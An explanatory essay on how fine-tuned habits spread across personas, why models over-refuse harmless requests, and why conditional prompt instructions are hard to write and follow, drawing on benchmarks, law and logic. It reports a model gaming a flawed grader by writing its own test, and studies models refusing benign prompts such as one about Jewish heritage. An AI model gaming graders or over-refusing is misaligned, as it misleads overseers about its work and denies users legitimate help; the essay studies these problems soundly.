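Outsiders cannot rerun OpenAI's training, but in *The Persona Hierarchy Model*, Zhao, Wu and colleagues (2026) trained small models to mention goblins too. They first had a model answer 10,000 ordinary requests as a nerdy, playful mentor who must always mention a goblin. When a user asked for the time in Perth, for example, the answer included a piece of ancient goblin wisdom. The researchers then fine-tuned the small models on these answers under one fixed system prompt and measured how often the models mentioned goblins under that prompt and others.

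The table gives averages over three prompts that each assign the model a persona. In the last row, the model had goblin training without any system prompt before it had the same training with a persona prompt:

| Goblin training | Mentions under the persona prompt | Mentions under other prompts |
|---|---|---|
| With the persona prompt only | 63.8% | 0.4% |
| Without a system prompt only | 40.2% | 46.4% |
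| Without a system prompt, then with the persona prompt | 72.8% | 68.0% |

The first row shows that a habit can stay almost entirely within the persona in which it was trained, so shared parameters do not always cause it to spread. Much of the 68.0 percent was already there before the persona training, but after the earlier training, persona training still added about 22 percentage points under other prompts, compared with almost none without it.

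Earlier training had this effect even when it taught a different habit. Models first learned about goblins without a system prompt, then learned under a persona prompt to praise users' answers to maths problems. The praise spread more widely, and the gap between the persona prompt and the others shrank from 20.7 to 7.4 percentage points.

Zhao and colleagues explain this with a default persona, the helpful assistant that a model presents when it has no special instructions. They propose that this persona influences the model's behaviour in every other role, so training that alters it has widespread effects. To test this, they compared the model's internal activity under 15 system prompts with its activity under the default prompt, before any of this training. Behaviours learned under prompts further from the default stayed more confined. The correlation between distance and confinement, averaged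 over four behaviours, was 0.72 for Qwen3-4B and 0.59 for Llama-3.1-8B.

This suggests one way the goblins could have spread at OpenAI. If the models already occasionally mentioned creatures by default, training under the Nerdy prompt might have strengthened a habit that all the personalities shared. But the experiments differ from OpenAI's training in important ways. Zhao and colleagues fine-tuned small models on answers that all mentioned goblins, whereas OpenAI's reward only made such answers score somewhat better.

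They also tested a way to confine a habit. It adds a penalty to the ordinary training loss:

*L* = *L*_task + E[ *D*_KL( π₀(·|*d*, *x*) ‖ π(·|*d*, *x*) ) ]

As in C3PO's losses, π₀ is the original model, π is the model being trained, and *x* is a user's request. The default prompt is *d*. *D*_KL measures how much the two models' probabilities for the answer differ, and E averages this difference over requests. The penalty grows if training under one prompt changes the answers under the default prompt.

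When Qwen3-4B learned the goblin habit under the system prompt "You are a helpful assistant", it also mentioned goblins in an average of 39.4 percent of answers under other system prompts, one of which was the Codex instruction almost word for word. The penalty reduced this average to 4.5 percent without weakening the habit under the training prompt. Stephan and colleagues had earlier found that a similar limit on unrelated requests made their model follow feedback much less where the feedback did apply. In their study, whether the feedback applied depended on the content of the request, while here it depended on the system prompt, which is probably easier to learn.

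A further experiment used reinforcement learning, as OpenAI did, to train Qwen3-4B on programming problems scored by a flawed grader. The grader gave full marks if the model wrote its own test function that ran without an error. After ordinary training, the model exploited this flaw in 49.8 percent of answers under the training prompt and 53.6 percent under a prompt that told it not to. A version of the penalty cut this to at most 0.2 percent under all four prompts tested, and the model kept most of its improvement at solving problems.

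The penalty removed the cheating even under the training prompt, where the method was not designed to prevent it directly. This is welcome for cheating, but the same penalty might also suppress playfulness if a developer used it while training a playful personality.

Other researchers have tried to confine a behaviour by attaching it to an invented token, a piece of text that appears nowhere else. *Inoculation Midtraining with Learned Neologisms* (2026) reports that the behaviour still appeared without the token. Prompts that negated the condition also often triggered it, although the effect varied widely between training runs. The model had learned to respond more to the token than to the meaning of the sentence around it. Safety training can fail in a similar way.

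### Refusing harmless requests

Developers train chat models to refuse requests that would help someone cause serious harm. Whether an answer would do so depends on what the user wants and what the answer would enable, and the model has to infer both. But if "kill" appears in many of the requests a model learns to refuse and in few of those it learns to answer, the word alone will usually predict the right response. A model that relies on it will over-refuse, meaning that it will refuse harmless requests that resemble harmful ones.

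Röttger and colleagues designed the benchmark XSTest in 2024 to detect when models refuse safe requests that resemble unsafe ones. It contains 250 handwritten safe prompts, such as how to kill (stop) a Python process, and matches safe prompts with unsafe ones of similar structure. The counterpart to the Python question might be about killing a person. A model that refuses both is probably reacting to the word "kill", while a model that answers both has failed to apply the safety rule. XSTest identified overfitting to words as a primary cause of false refusals, according to *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* (2026). OR-Bench, by Cui and colleagues, later expanded the approach to 80,000 prompts that look toxic but are benign, in ten categories.

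*Beyond Over-Refusal* (2025) introduced 580 prompts and marked the words in each that might cause a refusal. Some of the unsafe prompts were made by taking a safe prompt and removing or changing the detail that made it safe. A good model should change its answer when that detail changes, even though the alarming word remains.

Words that refer to a religious or ethnic group can trigger a refusal, as well as violent words. *The Refusal-Compliance Tradeoff* (Al Hasan and Biswas, 2026), an audit of 21 open models, describes a user who wrote that Judaism was their heritage and that they were proud to be Jewish. Llama-3-8B refused to reply because its response might seem discriminatory. The newer Llama-3.1-8B refused 16.32 percent of benign prompts that referred to Jewish people and 11.52 percent of those that referred to Latinos.

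Statements meant to show that a request is legitimate can make a model more likely to refuse it. *LLMs Prompted for Legal Context Refuse More* found that small models refused more when the prompt invoked legal authority, and it cites a cybersecurity study in which explicit authorisation also increased refusals. One possible reason is that people who try to get a model to do something harmful often claim to have permission, so training may have linked such claims with refusing.

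Gemini's refusals of harmless image requests in February 2024 may be another example, since Google said that the model had misread the requests as sensitive. Caution triggered by particular words could explain why requests for images of white people seemed to fail more often than others, even if no rule singled out a group. The uneven refusals in Al Hasan and Biswas's audit show that this is possible, but Google has not published evidence that would confirm it for Gemini.

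### How often current models refuse

XSTest no longer reveals much about leading models. In August 2026, Jordan (2026), in *Door-in-the-Face Requests and Refusal Behaviour in Large Language Models*, gave six models one attempt at each prompt from several benchmarks. The figures below count an answer as a refusal only when two other models both judged it to be one. OR-Bench-Hard is a difficult subset of OR-Bench, FalseReject is a newer collection of safe prompts, and StrongREJECT contains harmful requests that a model should refuse:

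| Model | XSTest (safe) | OR-Bench-Hard (safe) | FalseReject (safe) | StrongREJECT (harmful) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Claude Opus 5 | 0.4% | 6.2% | 15.7% | 80.8% |
| Claude Haiku 4.5 | 1.6% | 32.8% | 45.2% | 97.8% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 0.8% | 9.9% | 26.3% | 82.1% |
| GPT-5 mini | 2.8% | 25.9% | 36.7% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro | 0.4% | 19.3% | 27.1% | 97.4% |
| Gemini 3 Flash | 0.4% | 7.0% | 15.2% | 94.9% |

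The low XSTest rates may mean that models have learned to handle the kinds of sentence it uses, or that its prompts have become familiar since 2024. The much higher rates on OR-Bench-Hard and FalseReject show that over-refusal has not disappeared. Those rates don't represent ordinary use, however, because the prompts were included for looking harmful.

The figures for Claude Opus 5 also leave out requests blocked by a separate classifier, a program Anthropic runs that can stop a request before or while the model answers. The classifier blocked 17.4 percent of the OR-Bench-Hard prompts, which brings the total share refused or blocked to 23.6 percent. On StrongREJECT, it blocked 16.3 percent, for a total of 97.1 percent. The model's own refusals alone therefore make Opus 5 seem much more permissive than the product people use.

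Even counts of refusals can be inaccurate when they rely on wording. A common automatic check looks for phrases that typically open refusals. Across all of Jordan's prompts, this check put GPT-5 mini's refusal rate at 32.8 percent, while the judges put it at 20.9 percent. The check's figure was higher because the model often opened with such a phrase and then answered. For Opus 5, which opens its refusals more conversationally, the check's figure was lower than the judges', at 7.0 percent compared with 11.5 percent.

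Developers' own figures can be far lower. *Claude Opus 4.5 model card alignment and safety*, a review posted on LessWrong, quotes a refusal rate of 0.23 percent for that model on Anthropic's benign requests, up from 0.05 percent for Claude Sonnet 4.5. Anthropic claimed in July 2026 that Claude Opus 5 had one of the lowest over-refusal rates of any recent model. Jordan's results for the model's written answers are broadly consistent with that claim, but those for the classifier are not. A refusal rate therefore means little unless readers know which prompts and which parts of the system it covers.

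### The trade-off with harmful requests

A simple model shows why developers tolerate some of these errors. Suppose a chatbot gives each request *x* a risk score *r*(*x*) and refuses when the score is above a threshold *t*:

- Over-refusal is the probability that *r*(*x*) > *t* for a harmless request.
- Harmful compliance is the probability that *r*(*x*) ≤ *t* for a harmful one.

As with the strength of the diversity instruction, raising or lowering *t* reduces one error and increases the other. A developer can reduce both errors only by improving the score. If the score depends mainly on the word "kill", questions about killing a process and killing a person will score about the same, and no threshold will separate them well.

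Al Hasan and Biswas found almost no correlation across their 21 models between refusing benign prompts and complying unsafely with toxic ones (*r* = −0.03). On OR-Bench, DeepSeek-R1-7B refused only 0.26 percent of benign prompts but complied unsafely with 29.71 percent of toxic ones. Airavata-7B did badly on both, refusing 40.70 percent of benign prompts and complying unsafely with 11.70 percent of toxic ones, while Qwen-2.5-7B kept both rates below 1 percent. None of these was a leading model in 2026. The result does not refute the trade-off, because the models differed in their ability to recognise harm as well as in their caution. A developer who adjusts the caution of one model can still face the full trade-off.

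Developers have made this choice in recent releases. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that in its cybersecurity tests for Claude Code, a coding tool, Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests much more reliably than Sonnet 4.6 but also refused legitimate ones more often. OpenAI's *Safety overview GPT‑6 Astra* describes training that lets the company make the model refuse more readily for users it has flagged as potentially high risk. In terms of the simple model, those users get a lower threshold than everyone else.

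A developer may also intend a model to refuse some harmless requests. When Anthropic released Claude Fable 5.1 in September 2026, it said it had chosen a wide safety margin because of the model's stronger cyber abilities, so its classifiers would continue to block some benign uses. It counted a blocked use as a false positive only if the classifier was not meant to block it. By that standard, a harmless request within the margin falls within the rule's intended scope, and blocking it is a drawback of the policy rather than over-application. A benchmark that labels requests only as safe or harmful can't be used to distinguish intended refusals from over-application.

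### Why the two problems need different training data

OpenAI's reward for creature metaphors covered the Nerdy setting, but the habit spread to ordinary conversations, where nobody had specified what should happen. Refusal training is different because developers do want a safety rule to apply in every conversation. The model goes wrong by learning to check for a condition that is easier to detect than harm and usually leads to the same answer.

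A developer could confine the goblins by training the model to keep its usual answers in other settings. Almost any ordinary request would help, since most answers should contain no goblins. Random requests would do much less to reduce over-refusal, because few of them contain the misleading words. The training data needs to include harmless questions about killing processes alongside harmful ones about killing people, so that the word "killing" no longer predicts a refusal. C3PO's training data included both distant and closely related requests, so it is a better guide to over-refusal than a penalty that only protects the default persona.

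The goblin case also involved an easy substitute, but it stood in for the intended behaviour rather than the condition for that behaviour. OpenAI wanted playful answers, and the reward favoured creature words, which are an easy way to sound playful. Limiting the habit to the Nerdy personality would have spared most users, but Nerdy users would still have seen too many goblins. A reward that judged playfulness more accurately would have helped both groups.

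## Why conditional instructions are hard to write and to follow

Few developers who build on a model can retrain it, so most write the limits of a behaviour into the prompt. They use conditional instructions, such as "Vary people's ethnicity unless the request already settles it", which should take effect only when a stated condition holds. The developer has to word the condition so that it covers the right cases, and the model has to judge whether each request meets it. Lawyers and logicians studied the difficulty of writing such conditions long before language models existed.

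### Wording and purpose

In 1958, the legal philosopher H.L.A. Hart discussed an imaginary rule banning vehicles from a public park. Schauer (2008) follows the resulting debate in *A Critical Guide to Vehicles in the Park*. Hart argued that such a rule has a core of clear cases, such as ordinary cars, and a "penumbra" of doubtful ones, such as bicycles and roller skates. Lon Fuller, another legal philosopher, replied with an awkward case from the core. Suppose some patriots want to mount a working military truck on a pedestal in the park as a war memorial. A truck is a vehicle, but it is far from obvious that the rule should keep this one out. Fuller concluded that nobody can tell whether a rule applies without knowing its purpose.

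Schauer thinks Fuller found a real problem but misdescribed it. The truck makes a good counterexample only because "vehicle" has a meaning apart from the purpose of this rule. If the patriots had wanted to plant poppies instead, nobody would have seen a conflict. Schauer prefers another of Fuller's examples, a rule against sleeping in a railway station. The rule is meant to stop people from living there, but it also catches a passenger who nods off while waiting for a late train. No argument about the meaning of "sleeping" can exempt that passenger.

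Lawyers call a rule over-inclusive if it covers cases that its purpose does not require, and under-inclusive if it misses cases that its purpose does. The station rule is both, since it catches the passenger but misses someone who has spread out a mattress and lies awake on it. The wrongly covered cases are in the written scope, *W*, but outside the intended scope, *I*, and the missed cases are in *I* but outside *W*. Schauer's 1991 book *Playing by the Rules* traces both faults to the same cause. A rule picks out cases by a feature, such as being asleep, that usually indicates that its purpose applies, but the feature can be present when the purpose does not apply and absent when it does.

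More precise wording can clarify what a word covers. The developer of an image generator could specify that "people" includes statues but not shop mannequins. Even then, an unexpected case can make a clear word uncertain, a possibility the philosopher Friedrich Waismann called "open texture". For example, "king" seemed to refer to a person until someone asked DALL·E 3 for potato kings. But no definition of "people" would have helped with the German soldiers of 1943, because they were certainly people and, as with the sleeping passenger, following the clear wording gave the wrong result.

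People also rely on a rule's wording. *An Experimental Guide to Vehicles in the Park*, by Struchiner, Hannikainen and Almeida, reports experiments in which a rule's text and purpose both affected whether participants thought someone had broken it, but the text had a larger effect.

### Rules and standards

A developer could ask the model to use its judgement instead of listing cases. In *Rules Versus Standards*, Kaplow (1992) analyses the same choice in law and distinguishes rules from standards by when their content is decided. Lawmakers decide what a rule requires before people act, while whoever applies a standard to a case decides afterwards what it requires. A speed limit of 70 miles per hour is a rule. Montana once used a standard instead, requiring drivers to go at a "reasonable" and "prudent" speed.

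Kaplow argues that rules typically take more work to create than standards but less work to interpret and apply. People are also more likely to follow a rule if they can easily work out what it requires.

The image developer could write the rule "Do not vary ethnicity if the request contains a year before 1950" or the standard "Vary ethnicity where the request leaves it open." A model can easily check for a year, but the rule misses "a Viking crew". The standard covers the Vikings, but the model has to decide each time what counts as open, and the developer cannot predict its decision. OpenAI's instruction to Codex, which allowed creatures only where they were "absolutely and unambiguously relevant", is also a standard.

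A court takes months to apply a standard to one dispute, whereas a language model takes very little time to apply one to a request. For a developer, the main drawback of a standard is the errors, which recur across millions of requests.

Kaplow separates the choice between rules and standards from the choice between simple and complex laws. A rule can set a single speed limit or different limits for different roads, vehicles and weather. Extra detail can make a rule less over-inclusive without turning it into a standard. So a developer who distrusts the model's judgement could keep adding detail, but this would only work if the list of exceptions were finite.

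### "Unless" without an end

Early AI researchers ran into this difficulty when they tried to write common sense as sentences of logic from which a program would deduce what to do. In *Circumscription* (1980), the computer scientist John McCarthy described the qualification problem. A program that plans a river crossing needs a rule that a boat can carry people across, but if the boat is a rowboat, the oars and rowlocks must be present, unbroken and the right fit for each other. However many conditions the programmer adds, someone can think of another. McCarthy imagines an irritating puzzle-solver who objects that the boat might leak and, after hearing that it doesn't, that a sea monster might swallow it.

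McCarthy's solution was a form of reasoning in which a program assumes that the only obstacles are the ones it can identify. He describes the resulting conclusions as conjectures that the program has all the relevant facts, and it may have to withdraw them when it receives new information. In ordinary logic, by contrast, adding a premise never removes a conclusion.

The logician Raymond Reiter published a different approach the same year. His default logic represents statements of the form "normally, unless". A default for the image generator would look like this:

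request for people(*x*) : ethnicity open(*x*) / vary ethnicity(*x*)

Under a default rule, a program asked for an image of people may conclude that it should vary their ethnicity if nothing it knows contradicts the assumption that the request leaves ethnicity open. Nothing contradicts that assumption for "a doctor", so the program varies ethnicity. It will do the same for "German soldiers in 1943" unless it knows that this army and date settle the question.

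The default doesn't list its exceptions, but the program still needs the facts that create them. If it has no facts about the Wehrmacht, it keeps the default assumption and gets the soldiers wrong. Default logic therefore leaves the exceptions out of the instruction and relies on whoever applies it to know the relevant facts. This should suit a language model, which has learned far more history than a developer could fit into a prompt. But the model has to use that history when it processes the request, which it failed to do in the example of the Norwegian whaling crew.

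Hart also thought that nobody could list all the exceptions to a rule such as keeping promises. Someone who has promised to visit a friend, for example, may break that promise in order to look after a person who is dangerously ill. Yet Hart held that "a rule that ends with the word 'unless …' is still a rule". Holton (2010), in *The Exception Proves the Rule*, asks what should follow "unless". If Hart is right, a complete list is impossible. Writing "unless there is reason not to" makes the rule trivial.

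Holton proposes that the clause refer to other principles without listing them. A principle applies unless another true principle supersedes it. In his first definition, the superseding principle must include every condition of the original, add at least one more, and reach an incompatible verdict. For example, "killing in self-defence is not wrong" supersedes "killing is wrong". The exception for soldiers in 1943 would likewise supersede the general instruction to vary people, because every request for such soldiers is also a request for people.

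Schauer disagrees with Hart that rules necessarily have an open "unless". Courts do sometimes add exceptions, as in 1889, when a New York court refused to let a man inherit from the grandfather he had murdered, although the wording of the statute on wills gave him the property. But a legal system may also accept a bad result to keep judges and police officers from changing a rule whenever they think, perhaps mistakenly, that they know better. Developers have a similar reason for caution, because a model with an open "unless" can exempt the soldiers, but it can also stop varying chief executives on the grounds that most are white men.

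### Six exceptions to one instruction

Suppose a developer starts with "Show a range of people" and adds an exception after each complaint:

| Exception | Request that prompted it | What the user wanted |
|---|---|---|
| Stated ethnicity | "A white veterinarian with a dog" | A white veterinarian |
| Historical setting | "German soldiers in 1943" | Soldiers who look like those in the historical record |
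| Place | "A village wedding in rural Japan" | Mostly Japanese guests |
| Family relation | "Identical twins on their birthday" | Two people who look alike |
| Existing artwork | "Leonardo's *Last Supper*" | The figures as Leonardo painted them |
| Established fictional character | "Pippi Longstocking" | The red-haired girl from the books |

Each exception fixes the request beside it. The trouble starts when a request falls under two of them.

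Leonardo's *Last Supper* is an existing artwork with a historical setting, so two exceptions apply to it. The exception for history calls for men from first-century Judea, while the exception for artworks calls for the figures as Leonardo painted them in the 1490s. Most users who ask for the *Last Supper* want the painted figures, so the developer might give the artwork exception priority. But if a user asks for Leonardo's composition with the apostles as they would really have looked, both exceptions still apply, and the one for history should take priority.

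George Washington in the musical *Hamilton* is both a historical figure and an established character. A model asked to depict him should follow the musical, whose original production cast a Black actor in the role. A white couple with their adopted Korean daughter fall under the exceptions for both stated ethnicity and family relation, and a model that made all relatives look alike would ignore what the user wrote.

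Two exceptions can also apply to the same picture without conflicting. If the picture shows Pippi Longstocking at a market in Lagos, the exception for characters covers her and the exception for places covers the crowd. A model that applied either exception to everyone in the picture would get it wrong. The instruction therefore has to specify whom each exception covers as well as when it applies.

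Holton's definition does not settle these conflicts, because neither exception includes all the conditions of the other. A request can have a historical setting without involving an artwork, or involve an artwork without having a historical setting. A further rule for requests with both features could supersede both exceptions, but the developer would have to write it. Similarly, when two defaults lead to incompatible conclusions, Reiter's logic produces two sets of beliefs, each consistent on its own, and does not choose between them.

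With six features that are each present or absent, there are 2⁶ = 64 combinations. One has none of the features and six have exactly one, which leaves 57 with two or more. Many of these will never come up, and in many others the exceptions agree, but the developer still has to consider each combination to find out which ones need their own rule. A seventh exception would double the total to 128. The real number of cases is higher, because the features are not simply present or absent. "Place" might mean a Japanese village, where one group predominates, or an airport in Dubai, where the exception hardly narrows anything. The two requests about Leonardo also show that a single combination can require different answers.

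Ranking the exceptions would at least give some answer for all 64 combinations. *Aligning Judge Models to Be Logically Consistent Multi-Rule Interpreters* (2026) uses a different kind of ranking in a prompt for models that check whether a reply breaks a set of rules. Each rule and instruction has one of five levels of authority. Nobody in the conversation can override a "root" rule, but context alone can override a "guideline". A rule does not apply if it conflicts with the letter or intent of something with higher authority.

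If the developer made "Show a range of people" a guideline, a date in the request could override it without a written exception. That would help with the soldiers but not with the Leonardo requests, because both exceptions come from the same developer and have the same authority.

### Do models notice the condition?

Even small models can handle a simple condition when nothing else competes with it. *Test, then Route* (2026) tested Gemma-3-4B, an open model from Google, on rules with two outcomes, such as flagging an order if the total exceeds a limit and otherwise approving it. The model answered 98.4 percent of 228 screened items of this type correctly. The researchers infer from its internal activity that it tests the condition first and selects the answer a few layers later.

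Real prompts are harder. Qi, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *AGENTIF*, collected system prompts from 50 applications in which a model acts as an agent, carrying out tasks with software tools. They combined these with user requests to make 707 test instructions, which averaged 1,723 words and 11.9 constraints. They then separated plain constraints, such as including a keyword, from conditional ones, such as including the keyword if the output exceeds 100 words. The table gives the share of each kind that six of the models satisfied:

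| Model | Plain constraints | Conditional constraints |
|---|---|---|
| o1-mini | 59.8% | 37.5% |
| GPT-4o | 58.0% | 35.1% |
| Claude 3.5 Sonnet | 57.3% | 36.9% |
| DeepSeek-R1 | 56.1% | 41.4% |
| DeepSeek-V3 | 54.9% | 41.5% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 53.5% | 36.6% |

The gap between the columns runs from 13 to 23 percentage points. Part of it could exist only because the conditional constraints asked for harder things. To check this, Qi and colleagues took the conditional constraints that each of four models had failed, deleted the condition, and presented the rest as a plain requirement. They attributed the original failure to a misjudged condition if the model now succeeded, which happened for more than 30 percent of the failures.

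That cause is enough to explain most of the gap. GPT-4o failed 64.9 percent of the conditional constraints. If deleting the condition fixed 30 percent of those failures, its success rate would rise from 35.1 to about 55 percent, close to its 58.0 percent on plain constraints. The estimate is rough because rewriting a constraint as a plain requirement may also make it more prominent, and because Qi and colleagues did not retest the constraints that the models had already satisfied.

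These are all errors of under-application. *AGENTIF* does not measure the opposite error, because its scoring leaves out every constraint whose condition is false. A model that ignored the conditions and always included the keyword would lose no points, so a score on this benchmark can't show whether a model would wrongly apply a rule to the German soldiers.

*Benchmarking Complex Instruction-Following with Multiple Constraints Composition* (2024) introduced ComplexBench, an older benchmark that treats conditions as a separate category. Of its 1,150 instructions, 350 contain a "selection", where a condition determines which of several instructions the model should carry out, and another 85 combine selections with sequences of steps. These selections require the model to choose the right task, as do the rules in *Test, then Route*, where it either flags the order or approves it. That is different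 from requiring the model to do nothing.

To test whether a model ignores a conditional instruction when it doesn't apply, researchers have to include an instruction whose condition is false and check that the reply is the same as it would have been without it. Stephan and colleagues did this with near-scope requests, and Lu, Wu and Zhang did it with paired situations. Both groups found that models often applied instructions where they shouldn't have.

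*Beyond Similarity* (2026) describes a system that uses a separate model to check conditions. This model receives the request and one rule's condition, but not the rule's action. The designers hide the action because the model might otherwise select a rule whose action looks useful even though its condition does not hold. A model that reads the whole instruction could make the same mistake, since "show a range of people" sounds like a good idea for almost any picture. The separate model must also answer no when a condition is ambiguous, which reduces over-application but makes under-application more likely.

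*AGENTIF* also contains an equivalent of the colliding exceptions. About a quarter of its instructions include what Qi and colleagues call meta constraints, which govern other constraints, for example by setting priorities among them. Models generally did worst when a meta constraint told them to follow only one specific constraint. The researchers suggest that the conflict with the remaining constraints may have confused the models.

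### How errors accumulate

A prompt with many conditions gives the model many chances to make a mistake. If it judges each condition correctly with probability *p*, and its errors are independent, it judges all *n* conditions correctly with probability *pⁿ*. For ten conditions and *p* = 0.95, this is 0.95¹⁰ ≈ 0.60, so the model would misjudge at least one condition in about 40 percent of its replies.

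| Accuracy on each condition | All 6 correct | All 10 correct | All 50 correct |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 53% | 35% | 0.5% |
| 95% | 74% | 60% | 8% |
| 99% | 94% | 90% | 61% |
| 99.9% | 99% | 99% | 95% |

Independence means that a mistake about one condition does not change the chance of a mistake about another. This is a strong assumption, because a model that does not realise a request is historical may misjudge several conditions together. The model would get all ten conditions right 95 percent of the time if its errors always occurred together, but only 50 percent of the time if no two errors ever occurred in the same reply. The calculation also assumes that *p* stays the same as the prompt gets longer.

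Most measurements of this effect use plain instructions. In *Large Language Models Can Follow Instructions, But Not Many at Once*, Vasileva (2026) gave 15 models one to twelve constraints at a time and used a program to check each constraint, making 369,753 checks in total. With eight constraints, models met about 41 percent of the individual constraints and met all eight in 5.7 percent of cases. That is about 70 times the rate expected if errors were independent, which is 0.41⁸, or about 0.08 percent.

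The errors evidently cluster, but not necessarily within each model. If the 41 percent is an average over all the models, differences between them could produce the same result. For example, if a third of the models passed 80 percent of the constraints and the others passed about 21 percent, the average would be 41 percent. Even with independent errors, the models would then satisfy all eight constraints in about 5.6 percent of cases, almost all of them from the better models. The formula is therefore safer to apply to one model at a time than to an average.

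Instructions can also interfere with each other, in which case the formula's estimate is too high. *When Instructions Multiply* (2025) asked models to write Python code that followed several style rules. When the only rule was a limit on characters per line, Gemini 1.5 Pro followed it 99 percent of the time and Claude 3.5 97 percent. When there were five other rules, these rates fell to 20 and 2 percent. But for general writing instructions, accuracy on each one stayed relatively steady as more were added, while the share of replies that satisfied all of them kept falling, much as the formula predicts.

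The scoring method matters too. *Instruction Capacity* (Kutomanov, 2026), a review of this research, notes that with ten instructions, a language model scored 65.7 percent of replies as following all of them, while a program scored only 21.3 percent that way. If errors are independent, those totals correspond to about 96 and 86 percent accuracy on each instruction. A fairly lenient judge can therefore make a ten-instruction prompt look three times as reliable as it is. *AGENTIF* uses GPT-4o for part of its scoring, so its figures may be too high for the same reason.

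Rewriting the list does not seem to help much. *Prompt Design at Scale* (Kutomanov, 2026) tested 10 to 160 rules in different formats, some in the system prompt and some in the user's message. By 80 rules, almost every reply from all five models broke at least one rule, regardless of presentation. This is roughly what we would expect from moderately accurate models as errors accumulate. A model that independently follows each rule 95 percent of the time would follow all 80 in about 1.7 percent of replies. At 99 percent accuracy on each rule, 45 percent of replies would still have been perfect.

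Part of the difficulty is keeping track of the instructions. In one experiment that Kutomanov describes, users added formatting requirements over conversations of up to 20 turns. When all the requirements were repeated at the end, the share that models satisfied rose by an average of 22.3 percentage points, so the models could evidently meet many of the requirements they had missed.

Kutomanov's own experiment removes most of these complications. GPT-4o mini received meaningless text and a list of rules, each telling it to replace every occurrence of one word with another. Every rule has a trivial condition and a single right result, and no rule affects another. From 642,430 replacements, Kutomanov estimates that the model could handle 37 or 38 rules while making 95 percent of the replacements correctly. When every word in the text needed replacing, this fell to 18 or 19. The estimate counts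 only words that a rule covers, so it too measures whether the model applies rules where it should, not whether it leaves other words alone.

### What stronger models change

Most of the models in these tests are old by 2026 standards, and the table of probabilities suggests why a better model might mostly avoid the problem. If accuracy on each condition rises from 95 to 99.5 percent, the chance of getting all ten conditions right rises from 60 to 95 percent, even though the improvement would barely show on a test of single instructions.

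Earlier comparisons between models support this. Kutomanov describes IFScale, a 2025 benchmark in which 20 models had to include between 10 and 500 given words in a business report. As the list grew, most models' accuracy fell steadily or steeply, but the reasoning models o3 and Gemini 2.5 Pro stayed almost perfect up to a certain number of words, then declined. In another 2025 benchmark, with up to 20 criteria per conversation, GPT-5 met all of them in 77.9 percent of conversations on average.

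Results from 2026 show that models have improved but still do not follow constraints reliably. Vasileva's strongest model satisfied all the constraints more than half the time until there were seven, whereas 12 of the 15 models fell below half at three or fewer. But a prompt with seven constraints is shorter than most of those that Qi and colleagues collected from real applications. Long conversations make constraints even harder to follow. In SEQUOR, a 2026 benchmark that Kutomanov reviews, constraints stay in force for 50 turns, and accuracy fell by more than 11 percent with one constraint and by more than 38 percent with several.

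These tests all use plain constraints, so they may understate the difficulty of conditional ones. The best evidence on how the newest models handle conditions comes from Lu and colleagues' tests of stored preferences, in which even the best models seldom answered correctly in both situations. But those conditions were unwritten, so the results do not show how often the models would misjudge an exception that a developer had stated. A small model's high score in *Test, then Route* suggests that stating exceptions explicitly helps a great deal.

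More accurate recognition of written conditions would also not solve the developer's side of the problem. A model that recognised historical settings and existing artworks without error would find both in each of the two requests about Leonardo. If the developer had ranked artworks above history, the model would draw the Italian apostles for both users, including the one who had asked how the apostles really looked.

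## Inferring a rule's limits from its purpose

A human illustrator with the same list of exceptions could easily handle the two requests about Leonardo. The exceptions exist so that users get the picture they asked for. One user asked for the painting and the other asked how the apostles really looked, so the illustrator would ignore the ranking for the second user, even though no written rule covers that request. A model could do the same if it treated an instruction as evidence of what its author wanted and inferred the instruction's limits from that.

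### Stated objectives as evidence

*Inverse Reward Design* (Hadfield-Menell, Milli and colleagues, 2017) gives a mathematical version of this idea for robots. In its example, an engineer, Alice, builds a robot to drive to a target. She expects it to cross grass and dirt, so she writes a reward function that favours short routes and penalises driving on grass. Then the robot comes to a patch of lava. Alice never thought of lava, so her function gives it an arbitrary value, and a robot that follows the function literally may drive into it.

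Hadfield-Menell and colleagues have the robot work backwards, from the reward Alice wrote to the objectives that could have led her to write it. They assume that designers tend to choose a stated objective that produces good behaviour in the situations they have in mind. Let *s* be the stated objective, *t* the true one, and *M* the situations the designer considered. In simplified notation, the assumption is:

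*P*(*s* | *t*, *M*) ∝ exp( β · *V*(*s*, *t*, *M*) )

*V* is the average score, judged by *t*, of a robot that pursues *s* in *M*. The number β measures how good the designer is at choosing objectives. If β is 0, the designer chooses at random, and if β is very large, the designer almost always chooses the best statement available. Bayes' rule then gives the probability of each true objective:

*P*(*t* | *s*, *M*) ∝ *P*(*s* | *t*, *M*) · *P*(*t*)

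An objective is plausible if it was plausible before the designer's statement and if that statement would have served the objective well in the situations the designer considered.

Alice's situations contained no lava, so *V* is the same whether her true objective penalises lava heavily, slightly or not at all. Her statement fits all these objectives equally well, so it should not change the robot's beliefs about lava. A robot that reads the statement literally would treat Alice's oversight as a deliberate choice.

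To choose a route, the robot samples objectives that fit the statement and plans for the worst of them at each step. Some of the sampled objectives penalise lava severely, so the robot drives around it.

They tested this inference in a simulated grid world. The designer's map was 70 percent dirt and 30 percent grass, and the robot's new map was 5 percent lava. Robots that used the inference entered the lava less often than robots that took the reward literally, even when they had no label for lava and received only 50 raw sensor values for each square. Both kinds of robot did worse when a classifier trained on the familiar terrains interpreted those values first. The literal robots did worse because the classifier was fairly likely to label at least one patch of lava as the target. The inference became harder for the other robots because they had to reason about terrain that the classifier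 had already sorted.

A robot this cautious will avoid everything unfamiliar, even what Hadfield-Menell and colleagues call "a giant pot of gold". The method also needs a prior that gives some probability to the true objective, or something close to it. The researchers expected robots would eventually have to ask their designers follow-up questions.

Inferring a rule's limits from its purpose has been compared to the way people interpret speech, which Grice studied. Someone who hears that some of the apples are red usually concludes that not all of them are, because a speaker who meant all of them would have said so. The same reasoning can apply to a rule in a prompt.

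### The diversity rule as evidence

Suppose an image model reads the instruction "Show people of varied ethnicity" and considers two hypotheses about its author. The numbers here are invented:

- Hypothesis A is that the author wants variety in every picture. Its prior probability is 0.05, because few developers would want varied Wehrmacht soldiers.
- Hypothesis B is that the author wants variety when the request leaves ethnicity open. Its prior probability is 0.95.

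If the author considered only open requests, such as "a doctor", both hypotheses predict this wording equally well, say with probability 0.9. Then:

*P*(A | wording) = (0.05 × 0.9) / (0.05 × 0.9 + 0.95 × 0.9) = 0.05

The prior stands, because the wording contains no information about the soldiers.

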